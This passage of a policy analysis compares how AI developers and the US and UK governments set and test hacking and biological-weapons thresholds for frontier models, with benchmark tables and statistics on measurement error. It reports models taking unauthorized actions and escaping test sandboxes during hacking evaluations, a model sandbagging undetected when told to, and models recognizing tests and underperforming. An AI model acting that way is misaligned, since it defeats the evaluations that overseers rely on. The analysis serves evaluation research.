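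Smaller developers bear much of the burden. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework, so most smaller developers probably have nothing to submit today. But if one of them caught up and built a model as good as Astra, it would lack OpenAI's experience of the process. It would have to guess whether the model was covered, and might plan a launch that officials then asked it to postpone. Its investors and customers would have to guess as well.

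Secrecy also makes it nearly impossible to check whether the government treats companies alike. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who delays one company's model while approving a rival's that his family has invested in, or who gives one political party early access before an election. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but argues that outsiders would not find out under the present arrangement. The think tank regularly criticizes the administration, but people with different politics share the concern. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach.

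Calling it licensing may go a little too far. The best evidence for compulsion is the June order against Anthropic and the request to OpenAI two weeks later, and both predate the framework. It is not yet clear what the government would do to a company that declined a review. But the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concludes that American developers can lose a flagship product under criteria the public has never seen, and a company deciding whether to decline would have to consider that risk.

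The White House has not disclosed whether any allied government can be a trusted partner, which leaves those governments in a similar position to the smaller companies. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AISI tested both GPT-5.6 and Astra, and its results are among the few outside checks on how the two compare. If the framework restricted such testing, people would have less evidence for judging the government's own decisions.

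## Hacking ability in three developers' system cards

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) appeared in October 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with a system card on November 9, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, came out on November 17. All three reports discuss hacking at some length, but the companies don't measure hacking ability against the same kind of threshold. This complicates comparisons for an official who wants to treat the companies alike.

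### What the thresholds measure

OpenAI's Critical threshold is the most specific, but it still requires some judgment. Its condition on writing exploits includes the phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a tester has to decide how many systems are "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened".

On release day, OpenAI described its finding about GPT-6 Astra in slightly weaker terms. It wrote that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs an occasional hint would fit that description but might not meet the threshold, which allows no human intervention.

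A developer must also decide how sure it has to be that a model has reached a threshold before it adds safeguards. In August, OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary tests, it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. By September it had concluded that Astra was over the threshold. A developer that acts as soon as it can't rule out a level will add safeguards earlier than one that waits for proof, even if their thresholds are worded identically.

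Anthropic, by contrast, sets out its two hacking tiers in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers revised thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. The Mythos 5.2 system card covers hacking in its own chapter, after the evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

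Hacking tests have still indirectly affected Anthropic's conclusions under the policy. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in which models had misbehaved during hacking evaluations. The new rating reflected greater uncertainty about how models behave, and a model with the same hacking scores but no such incidents might have kept the old rating.

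Google's Critical Capability Levels are levels at which a model could pose a severe risk without additional mitigations, under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, adopted in April 2026. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the level for hacking concerned uplift, meaning whether the model would help enough with high-impact attacks to add severe harm. The April version also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes as a way to start assessing and reducing risks before they become critical. The Argon report separately assesses the model against tracked levels for weapons and for loss of control, but its hacking chapter assesses it only against the critical level.

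These differences can reverse a decision. Suppose Aster's new model can break into many well-defended networks by itself. It would very likely cross a threshold like OpenAI's, which is based on what a model can do alone. Whether it crosses a threshold for uplift depends on what attackers already have, because the model adds little if a free one can do the same. If Aster's filters stop nearly all misuse, the risk that remains after release may be low under either threshold. Now suppose Birch's model never completes an attack alone but lets a criminal gang work three times as fast. It would stay below OpenAI's threshold but could well cross one for uplift.

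The same model can also fall on different sides of an uplift threshold at different times. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that the leading developers founded, and its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that an ability that is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice. An uplift threshold therefore shifts as rivals release their models, much like the White House's "state-of-the-art" test. The Forum also considers clear thresholds inherently difficult to set because defenders and attackers need many of the same abilities.

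The companies' reports and recent tests compare as follows. Where an entry names an earlier model, it applies to that model.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest safety report | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Hacking threshold | Critical: exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or new kinds of complete attack, without human help | Tier 2: complete operations alone and new attack methods. The main safety policy is separate | Critical Capability Level: severe risk without additional mitigations |
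| Tests | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, expert-led attacks on hardened software (GPT-6 Astra) | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 (Mythos 5.1) | SEC-bench Pro (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Attempts and effort | Scores at several levels of reasoning effort (GPT-5.6) | One try per CyberGym task, ten per Cybench puzzle (Mythos Preview) | A separate section on elicitation |
| Safeguards during tests | Relaxed, as for vetted defenders (GPT-6 Astra) | Off | Off (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
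| Outside testers | AISI, on hacking | METR, on AI research; AISI, on hacking (Mythos Preview) | A separate section on outside hacking tests |
| Rating | Both models Critical | Tier 1 (Mythos 5) | At the alert threshold, below the critical level (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The OpenAI rating comes from a passage of the card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The Google rating comes from ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* and is less informative because Gemini 3.1 Pro is older than Argon.

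Even a written threshold may not explain a particular rating. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's newest system card and complained that the company collects a lot of data on the risks its policy covers and then decides by overall impression. He thought most of the resulting decisions were good, which is a reasonable defense of Anthropic's judgment but gives a rival little help in working out how its own model would have been rated.

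The three companies have nevertheless made similar arrangements for vetted users. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, and security organizations can apply for the less restricted version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI has a program for vetted defenders, and Google has one called Fairwind. A developer could therefore guess from what its rivals do that it should reserve the most dangerous hacking work for vetted users, but their behavior would not show which score makes this necessary.

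### Tests that two companies share

At least four tests appear in more than one company's published results. ExploitBench is the Chrome test on which Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5. CyberGym measures whether a model can reproduce known flaws. ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro are other difficult security benchmarks.

| Test | OpenAI's models | Another company's model |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | GPT-6 Astra: 100% | Claude Mythos Preview: 69% |
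| ExploitGym | GPT-5.5: 25.95%; GPT-5.5-Cyber: 39.5%; GPT-6 Astra: 42.4% | Claude Mythos 5.1: substantially ahead of Claude Opus 5 |
| CyberGym | GPT-5.5: 81.8%; GPT-5.5-Cyber: 85.6% | Claude Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| SEC-bench Pro | GPT-5.5: 63.1%; GPT-5.5-Cyber: 69.8% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 88.2% |

The GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber scores come from Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. The Carbon score comes from *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026), from The Culled Criterion, a news site that uses AI to help write its stories. GPT-6 Astra's ExploitGym score comes from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. All three articles are secondhand accounts of companies' own announcements, so they are better for showing how comparisons go wrong than for ranking the companies.

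The 18-point gap in the SEC-bench Pro row is between Google's Carbon and an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, so it does not show that Google is ahead of OpenAI. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented Carbon, released on October 28, as Google's strongest model. By then OpenAI had released two generations stronger than GPT-5.5, which dates from the spring. Google also ran its tests without guardrails. A useful comparison would test Carbon against GPT-6 Astra with the same safeguards removed from both.

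The ExploitGym scores are puzzling even within one company. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical but not GPT-5.5-Cyber, yet Astra scored only about three points higher. Perhaps OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber more time or better tools. Its extra security training may also have helped it more on this benchmark than on the real, well-defended software that the threshold concerns.

OpenAI's progress looks much greater on ExploitBench than on ExploitGym. GPT-5.5 earned 34 percent of the ExploitBench points when Anthropic tested it, and Astra earned all of them. On ExploitGym, the score rose from about 26 percent for GPT-5.5 to 42 percent for Astra. Some of the difference may come from setup, or from Astra having seen ExploitBench answers in training. But a regulator using a 50 percent threshold would have restricted Astra based on ExploitBench and passed it based on ExploitGym.

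### GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos 5 on CyberGym

On CyberGym, GPT-5.5-Cyber solved 85.6 percent of the tasks and Mythos 5 solved 83.8 percent. If both companies used all 1,507 tasks, the gap of 1.8 points amounts to about 27 tasks. Random error alone could plausibly produce that gap.

The number of tries could also explain the 1.8-point gap. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview one try at each task. If it did the same with Mythos 5, that model failed about 244 tasks. If OpenAI allowed two tries, Mythos 5 would have caught up by solving 27 of those failures, or about one in nine, on a second try. Readers can't treat the gap as a difference between models until both companies disclose how many attempts they allowed and whether they counted the best one or the average.

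The choice of version matters even more. Ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 percent, 3.8 points less than GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is a larger gap than the one between GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos 5. Anthropic appears to be two points ahead when Mythos 5 is compared with ordinary GPT-5.5, but behind when it is compared with GPT-5.5-Cyber. Refusals would explain the whole gap between OpenAI's versions if ordinary GPT-5.5 refused about 57 of the tasks that GPT-5.5-Cyber attempted and solved. Extra training could also explain it, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

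Which versions to compare depends on the decision. An official worried about theft of the model, or about a jailbreak that removes every safeguard, should compare the most permissive versions, which are GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos 5, provided that neither refused any tasks. An official deciding what to allow on general sale should compare ordinary GPT-5.5 with Fable 5, filters included, and also find out how easily users can get around those filters, which the published CyberGym scores do not measure.

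Computing effort is another possible explanation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 shows how scores change with reasoning effort, meaning how much thinking a model does before it answers. This is good practice because a model's ability on a test is a range of scores at different levels of effort. If one company published its score at maximum effort and the other at an ordinary setting, the first company's model would look stronger even if the two models were identical. Tools can have the same effect, for example if one company lets the model run and inspect the software while the other gives it only the source code.

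Training data could also affect CyberGym scores. The test uses flaws that are already public, so a model trained on more recent text may have read about more of them, and would then score higher without being any better at finding new flaws.

GPT-5.5-Cyber would be above a threshold of 85 percent and Mythos 5 below it, for reasons that may be unrelated to which model is more dangerous. Their scores on this test are best read as a tie.

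They may still differ in hacking ability. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also nearly tied on CyberGym, although Mythos Preview did far better on ExploitBench. Using the same number of tries and computing budget would have made the CyberGym comparison fairer, but would not have revealed the difference that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

### The same test for several companies' models

An outside tester can remove many of these problems by running every model itself. The UK's AISI has come closest to doing this in public. It found GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview nearly tied, but the comparison was not completely fair because AISI had an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. A common test needs a rule about which version of each model to submit, and preferably a second test if the developer changes the model before release.

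The AI Security Institute's newest test is much harder. Most simulated networks have a planted route that leads an attacker to the target. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, that had no planted route. Its designers had considered likely threats, and the design had gone through a security review. A model could succeed only by finding a weakness the designers had missed, which is closer to what a real attacker does.

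GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before a technical fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's score can be reported as 11 out of 11 or, counting the interrupted run, 11 out of 12.

The results match OpenAI's own ratings very closely. OpenAI had rated Sol below Critical and both Astra models at Critical. Zero Energy tests something very similar to OpenAI's second condition for Critical, which concerns carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. An outside body, using a test that OpenAI did not build, found a sharp difference between Sol and the Astra models. This is some of the best available evidence that OpenAI's threshold marks a real change in ability and that the company applied it correctly.

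Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives reasons for caution about the test result. AISI had switched off the model's hacking safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. If the error helped all three models equally, it doesn't change their ranking, but it makes the network look easier to break into than AISI intended. The test also doesn't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company.

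The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The low cost matters for a release decision because an attacker who can afford one attempt can usually afford many. The run can't be compared with human performance, though, unless experts try the same network under the same conditions. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the result led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to tell organizations to reassess their resilience immediately.

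All three models in the Zero Energy results came from OpenAI, which is the results' main weakness for judging consistency. Running Mythos 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon on the same network would show whether they perform more like Astra or Sol. It couldn't show whether they are better than Astra, because Astra already succeeds every time. AISI's hardest network yet was too easy for the best models by the time the results came out. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) had warned in July that models were outgrowing the existing hacking tests, leaving policymakers without a clear way to predict what a model could do.

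AISI's procedure has also changed over time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests when Mythos 5 took its unauthorized actions in nine of 43 runs, but no longer is. AISI had a good reason for the change, but a model with internet access can look things up. If a newer model scored lower on the same challenge without access, the new conditions might be the reason. To compare the two models properly, AISI would have to test the older one again without access.

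A model's hacking ability and its tendency to go beyond its task can also move in opposite directions. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 was better than its predecessor at finding flaws but less prone to break out of its test environment. On a test of ability alone, it would look like the more dangerous model.

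Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes running models without their release safeguards as standard for hacking evaluations, so even with a perfect common test, each company's filters would have to be judged separately. OpenAI had to adjust the refusals of both GPT-6.2 models after finding that they were easier to jailbreak than before. Two companies whose models had identical hacking scores could need very different treatment if only one had fixed such a problem.

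CAISI is the obvious body to run a common test in the United States, since it has agreements with at least five developers. It has published cross-company comparisons before. In September 2025 it tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. A comparison like this uses the same tasks and the same tester for every model, but CAISI was comparing American models with Chinese ones, and it did not set a score at which a developer should delay a release.

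Other outside testers often examine only some of the risks. METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do on their own, assessed Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research before the model was released. The published summary, METR (2026), records observations from September 23, almost seven weeks before the release. METR wrote the first draft, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. METR was not paid. These details don't make the result unreliable, but they vary between testers, so "tested by outside experts" can describe quite different levels of access and independence.

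Evaluators can also combine many existing scores into an index without running new tests, as Epoch AI did in its review of Mythos Preview. Such an index depends less on any one benchmark, but it still reflects each developer's choices about attempts and effort, and someone has to choose which benchmarks to include.

### Reporting standards

If nobody runs a common test, developers can at least report their own tests in a common form. STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025, recommends that model reports disclose what each test contains and how it is graded, which version of the model the developer tested, how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities, how uncertain the scores are, and how people perform on the same tasks. The developer should also explain how the results led to its conclusion and what evidence would have changed it.

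The first version of STREAM dealt with chemical and biological evaluations, but most of it would also apply to hacking evaluations. If OpenAI and Anthropic followed it when reporting their CyberGym scores, readers would learn whether both companies had allowed the same number of tries and how much computing effort each had used. The two scores might be comparable. If they weren't, readers would know why and could ask one company to repeat the test with the other's settings.

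The most useful part of STREAM for predictability is probably its question about what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. A developer could report every score, setting and margin of error and still decide by overall impression. If it had to write down in advance that, say, a complete exploit against one hardened browser would lead it to restrict the model, rivals and customers could anticipate the decision. However, STREAM can't ensure that the condition is a good one, and two companies could follow the standard fully while choosing very different conditions.

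A reporting standard would also have to deal with tests that change after publication. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment evaluations and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions to the appendix of the existing system card. It had done something similar for hacking, running both Sol and Astra on its newer version of ExploitBench. Retesting an older model costs money and doesn't give the developer a new product to sell, but it lets readers tell whether a higher score reflects a stronger model or an easier test. To compare its models with a rival's in this way, a developer would need the rival's permission or at least ordinary customer access, and the rival's filters might block the tasks it wanted to measure.

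## Biological-weapons tests and scores close to a threshold

Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons are often smaller and slower than hacking tests. A computer can run 1,500 hacking tasks, while a biology test may need weeks of laboratory work or the opinions of scarce experts. Small tests give imprecise results, which matters most when a model is close to a threshold.

### How an error in a score becomes an error in a decision

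Suppose that the two hypothetical companies, Aster and Birch, now both count a model as over the threshold if it solves at least half the tasks in a test. Each company tests its own model on 40 tasks. Both models have a 55 percent chance of solving any given task, so both belong over the threshold.

The number of tasks solved follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin flips. A model with a 55 percent chance of solving each task solves 22 of 40 on average, but about 21 percent of the time it solves 19 or fewer and passes as safe. The companies get different verdicts when only one model falls short, which happens about one time in three (2 × 0.21 × 0.79). If each company uses 400 tasks, a model falls short only 2 percent of the time and the verdicts differ about 4 percent of the time.

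Now suppose Birch is worse at elicitation because it allows fewer tries or provides poorer tools. Its model is as capable as before but solves only 45 percent of the test tasks on average. With 40 tasks, Aster's model reaches the threshold 79 percent of the time and Birch's does so 32 percent of the time.

| Chance that the two companies get different verdicts | 40 tasks | 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
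| Same elicitation (both models at 55%) | 34% | 4% |
| Weaker elicitation at Birch (55% and 45%) | 61% | 96% |

A longer test removes the disagreement in the first row but makes the one in the second row almost certain. The difference in method can be small. If Birch allows one try at each task and Aster allows two, the second try raises the score from 45 to 55 percent if it succeeds on just 2 of every 11 tasks that failed the first time. Companies that want to be treated alike should therefore agree on the number of tries, the tools and the computing effort before they pay for more tasks.

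These figures assume that the tasks are independent and that each company draws its own. If both companies use the same 40 tasks, some easy and some hard, the scores vary somewhat less. If many tasks depend on the same skill, the scores vary more, and 400 tasks may give no more precision than 100 unrelated ones.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In biology, a test score is usually a stand-in for how much a model would help a person do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured that help directly. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and had them work alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

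Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants got goals but no instructions for reaching them. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks, which together stood in for part of the skilled work that worries biosecurity experts. The researchers registered this outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

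Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks. The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates nearly equal.

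Other results were more favorable to the models. On one core task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That analysis makes better use of the data than the registered result, but it deserves less weight because they chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

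The trial was large for its kind, but too small given how few participants finished without AI. When planning it, the researchers assumed that 18.8 percent would finish without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the much lower rate they saw without AI, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

### Which thresholds could the trial rule out?

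If a company set its threshold at tripling the rate at which novices complete this work, the trial would rule out that the models tested had reached it for the tasks and people involved, because the whole interval lies below three. The trial can't rule out a doubling or a 50 percent increase, and it can't establish that AI gave no help.

Anthropic's lower biology threshold, CB-1, covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The trial's participants resemble those people fairly well, but the trial excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The definition also puts no number on "significantly", so a company could cite the trial as reassurance if it took the word to mean tripling, but not if it took it to mean doubling. Anthropic's higher threshold concerns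 expert teams and novel weapons, and a study of novices has almost no bearing on those.

The trial is also an outdated guide to what current models can do. Its participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, several generations behind those on sale in late 2026. The participants may not have used even those models to their full ability. They had four hours of training in using AI, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyze, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

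*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect among novices working on a computer. Access to AI multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, and raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. These results would clearly cross a threshold of doubling, while the laboratory trial did not settle whether that threshold was crossed. Two companies with the same written threshold could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one tested with questions and the other in a laboratory. A laboratory trial is closer to the real danger, but it takes months, so a company can't easily run one before every release.

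### Anthropic's decisions, from Opus 4 to Mythos 5.2

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections against the model being stolen or misused for weapons, without having determined whether the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the company's policy at the time required the higher protections if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it.

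This clause put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe, so someone who knew the policy and the inconclusive test results could have predicted the decision. Anthropic described the step as proactive and said its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution, though the wording just quoted arguably required the step. The company reserved the right to relax the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It had been able to conclude that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them.

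By early 2026, that kind of conclusion was getting harder to reach. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release Claude Opus 4.6 under the same protections. But in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, he warned that Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the new February version of the policy put less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1.

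The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. According to a companion page, *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, partly because the model over-engineered its plans and couldn't tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic then changed the threshold's wording. The older text was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the newer text requires a model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists through a whole project. Anthropic called this a clarification, and it may be one, but the new wording makes it easier to judge a model below the threshold if it greatly helps a competent team without replacing the rare specialist.

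The September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long automated tasks where Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable. The margin of 0.01 on one task is probably well within measurement noise. The narrow margin made no practical difference, because Anthropic already treated earlier models as having reached CB-1 and had the matching safeguards in place.

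Anthropic had also updated a set of expert questions to work with newer models' settings for thinking and effort. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic reasonably considered the changes meaningless, since both models were far above the experts' average of 0.22 on both versions. But only Opus 5 would have exceeded a threshold of 0.57 on the old version, and only Mythos 5 would have exceeded it on the new one.

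The CB-2 decision depended more on the judgment of individual experts. On a scale from 0 to 4, the biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2 for how much it helped them. Two of the three chemistry experts rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist (a 3), and the third gave it a 0. Replacing one of the three could move their average by a full point.

The result of one exercise seemed somewhat at odds with the finding that the model can't substitute for scarce experts. Five biologists, each working with an expert in using AI, wrote defensive research plans, and graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. But there were only five teams, and the specialists were not necessarily the world-leading ones that CB-2 is about. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below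 the threshold because it had few new ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic still restricted access to the model's more advanced biology abilities, as it had with Mythos 5.

In an outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the reviewers agreed with the verdict but thought it relied too heavily on a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten. They also questioned the elicitation in an automated test that compared the model with human specialists. They estimated that the specialists had two to ten times the resources of the model, which had about $50 of tokens. They were also concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside assessment of the model's biology risks, although it had let outsiders test a similar version for other risks.

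In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated that model as having reached CB-1 too. Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again decided its model had not reached CB-2. In an exercise quoted by Mowshowitz, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how novel its ideas were. Biomedical organizations, like security ones, can apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

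Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below the CB-2 threshold, but he wanted to know what number would have put it over. The estimate of working days saved had nearly doubled without changing the verdict, so a rival can't tell whether 30 days would have changed it, or whether any number of days would while the feasibility score stayed at 3.

He also expected that someone would eventually find a way around these models' weaknesses, and he was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". Anthropic's reasons for a verdict of "not crossed" are mostly a list of things the model does badly. If better tools or a second model that checks the first one's plans fixed the worst of these weaknesses, the model's ability could jump without any warning in the earlier scores. This could happen even after the model had passed and been released.

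### Guard bands, repeated tests and the burden of proof

Engineers often reject a part that measures slightly inside the size limit, because measurement error means its true size may be outside. This margin is called a guard band. For an AI model, it means adding safeguards at a score somewhat below the real threshold, so that measurement error rarely causes a model above the threshold to be released without them.

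This also causes more false alarms, meaning safeguards or delays for models that did not need them. In the following example, the real threshold is a true success rate of 50 percent. A miss is a model exactly at that threshold that scores below the mark, and a false alarm is a model with a true success rate of 40 percent that reaches the mark.

| Mark at which safeguards apply | Misses | False alarms |
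|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 tasks (no guard band) | 44% | 13% |
| 15 of 40 tasks | 4% | 68% |
| 200 of 400 tasks (no guard band) | 48% | under 1% |
| 184 of 400 tasks | 5% | under 1% |

With 40 tasks, the guard band must be 12.5 percentage points wide to reduce misses to 4 percent, and it then wrongly flags most models whose true score is 40 percent. With 400 tasks, a 4-point band reduces misses about as much and causes very few false alarms at that level. A longer test is therefore worthwhile once everyone uses the same method, because the company can keep the band narrow. It still wouldn't protect against a model whose elicited score is 10 points too low, unless the band is wide enough to cover that error as well.

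Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos 5 and 5.1 worked like an informal guard band, since the company acted before it thought the models had reached CB-2. But it did not say how close to CB-2 a model must come to be restricted in this way. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* argues that a threshold placed only at the final level of danger biases verdicts towards "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels. Publishing such levels would make the next decision easier to predict, but it would help less with the jump that Mowshowitz fears, since a model could cross the whole band between one test and the next.

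False alarms make a model less useful. The safeguards on Fable 5 had been sending ordinary questions about health and biology to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an August update reduced these switches by about 85 percent. These false alarms came from filters rather than a test score, but an overly wide guard band harms users in much the same way.

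Repeating a test helps if someone fixes in advance how to combine the results. Take the 55 percent model again, which falls below 20 of 40 tasks about 21 percent of the time, and a 45 percent model, which wrongly reaches that mark about 32 percent of the time. Suppose each takes three tests with fresh tasks:

- If the majority of the three tests decides, the first model escapes 12 percent of the time and the second is caught 24 percent of the time. Both errors shrink.
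- If one result over the line is enough for safeguards, the first model escapes only 1 percent of the time, but the second is caught 68 percent of the time.
- If the developer may pick the most favorable result, the first model escapes 51 percent of the time.

A developer that fixes something in its model after each failed test and then retests it could end up following the third rule without intending to cheat. Registering the number of tests beforehand, as Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, would prevent this.

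A burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence can't settle the matter. On a 40-task test, a developer could show with about 95 percent confidence that its model's true success rate is below half only if the model solved 14 or fewer tasks. An official trying to show that the rate is above half would need the model to solve 26 or more. Neither side could prove its claim with a score from 15 to 25. A model with a true success rate of 55 percent would score in that range about 86 percent of the time, so the outcome would usually depend on which side had the burden of proof.

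The novice trial could also support either decision. If a rule required safeguards unless a developer showed that AI less than doubles novices' success, the trial would be insufficient and the safeguards would stay. The same trial would let the models be released under a rule that allowed release unless an official showed at least a doubling. Developers that set their thresholds in advance would therefore also have to specify in advance which decision follows from inconclusive evidence. Anthropic's 2025 policy did this. Its 2026 practice of "conservatively" treating models as having reached CB-1 has the same effect for that lower threshold, but it had no comparably clear rule for the extra restrictions it chose for models below CB-2.

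Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense if a miss could cause a catastrophe and a false alarm would only annoy customers. It also gives developers a reason to run larger and better tests, since only precise evidence can free them from the safeguards. The argument is weaker when a model would be withheld altogether, because a false alarm then keeps useful medical research tools from everyone, and small companies may not be able to afford the tests needed to prove their models safe.

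### Models that recognize a test

All of this assumes that the model performs as well as it can. A model that detects a test might deliberately do worse, or refuse more often than it would elsewhere. Suppose a model that can solve 55 percent of the tasks fails one in five of those. Its measured rate drops to 44 percent, and on a 400-task test it would reach the 50 percent threshold less than 1 percent of the time. A longer test would make the wrong verdict more likely, as it does when elicitation is poor.

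Because refusals lowered the scores, Anthropic ran several of the biology tests of Mythos 5.1 on an earlier version that it had trained to be helpful without the usual safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, though Anthropic thought this did not change its conclusions. A model that gives plausible wrong answers is much harder to detect than one that openly refuses.

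The evidence for deliberate underperformance comes from outside biology. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do badly on an evaluation without detection when testers told it to, but this doesn't show that it would do so unprompted. Anthropic's August risk report lists, as a limitation of its misalignment assessment, the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. The concern there is mainly that a model behaves well because it recognizes the test. A biology test has a different weakness, since a model only has to show less knowledge than it has.

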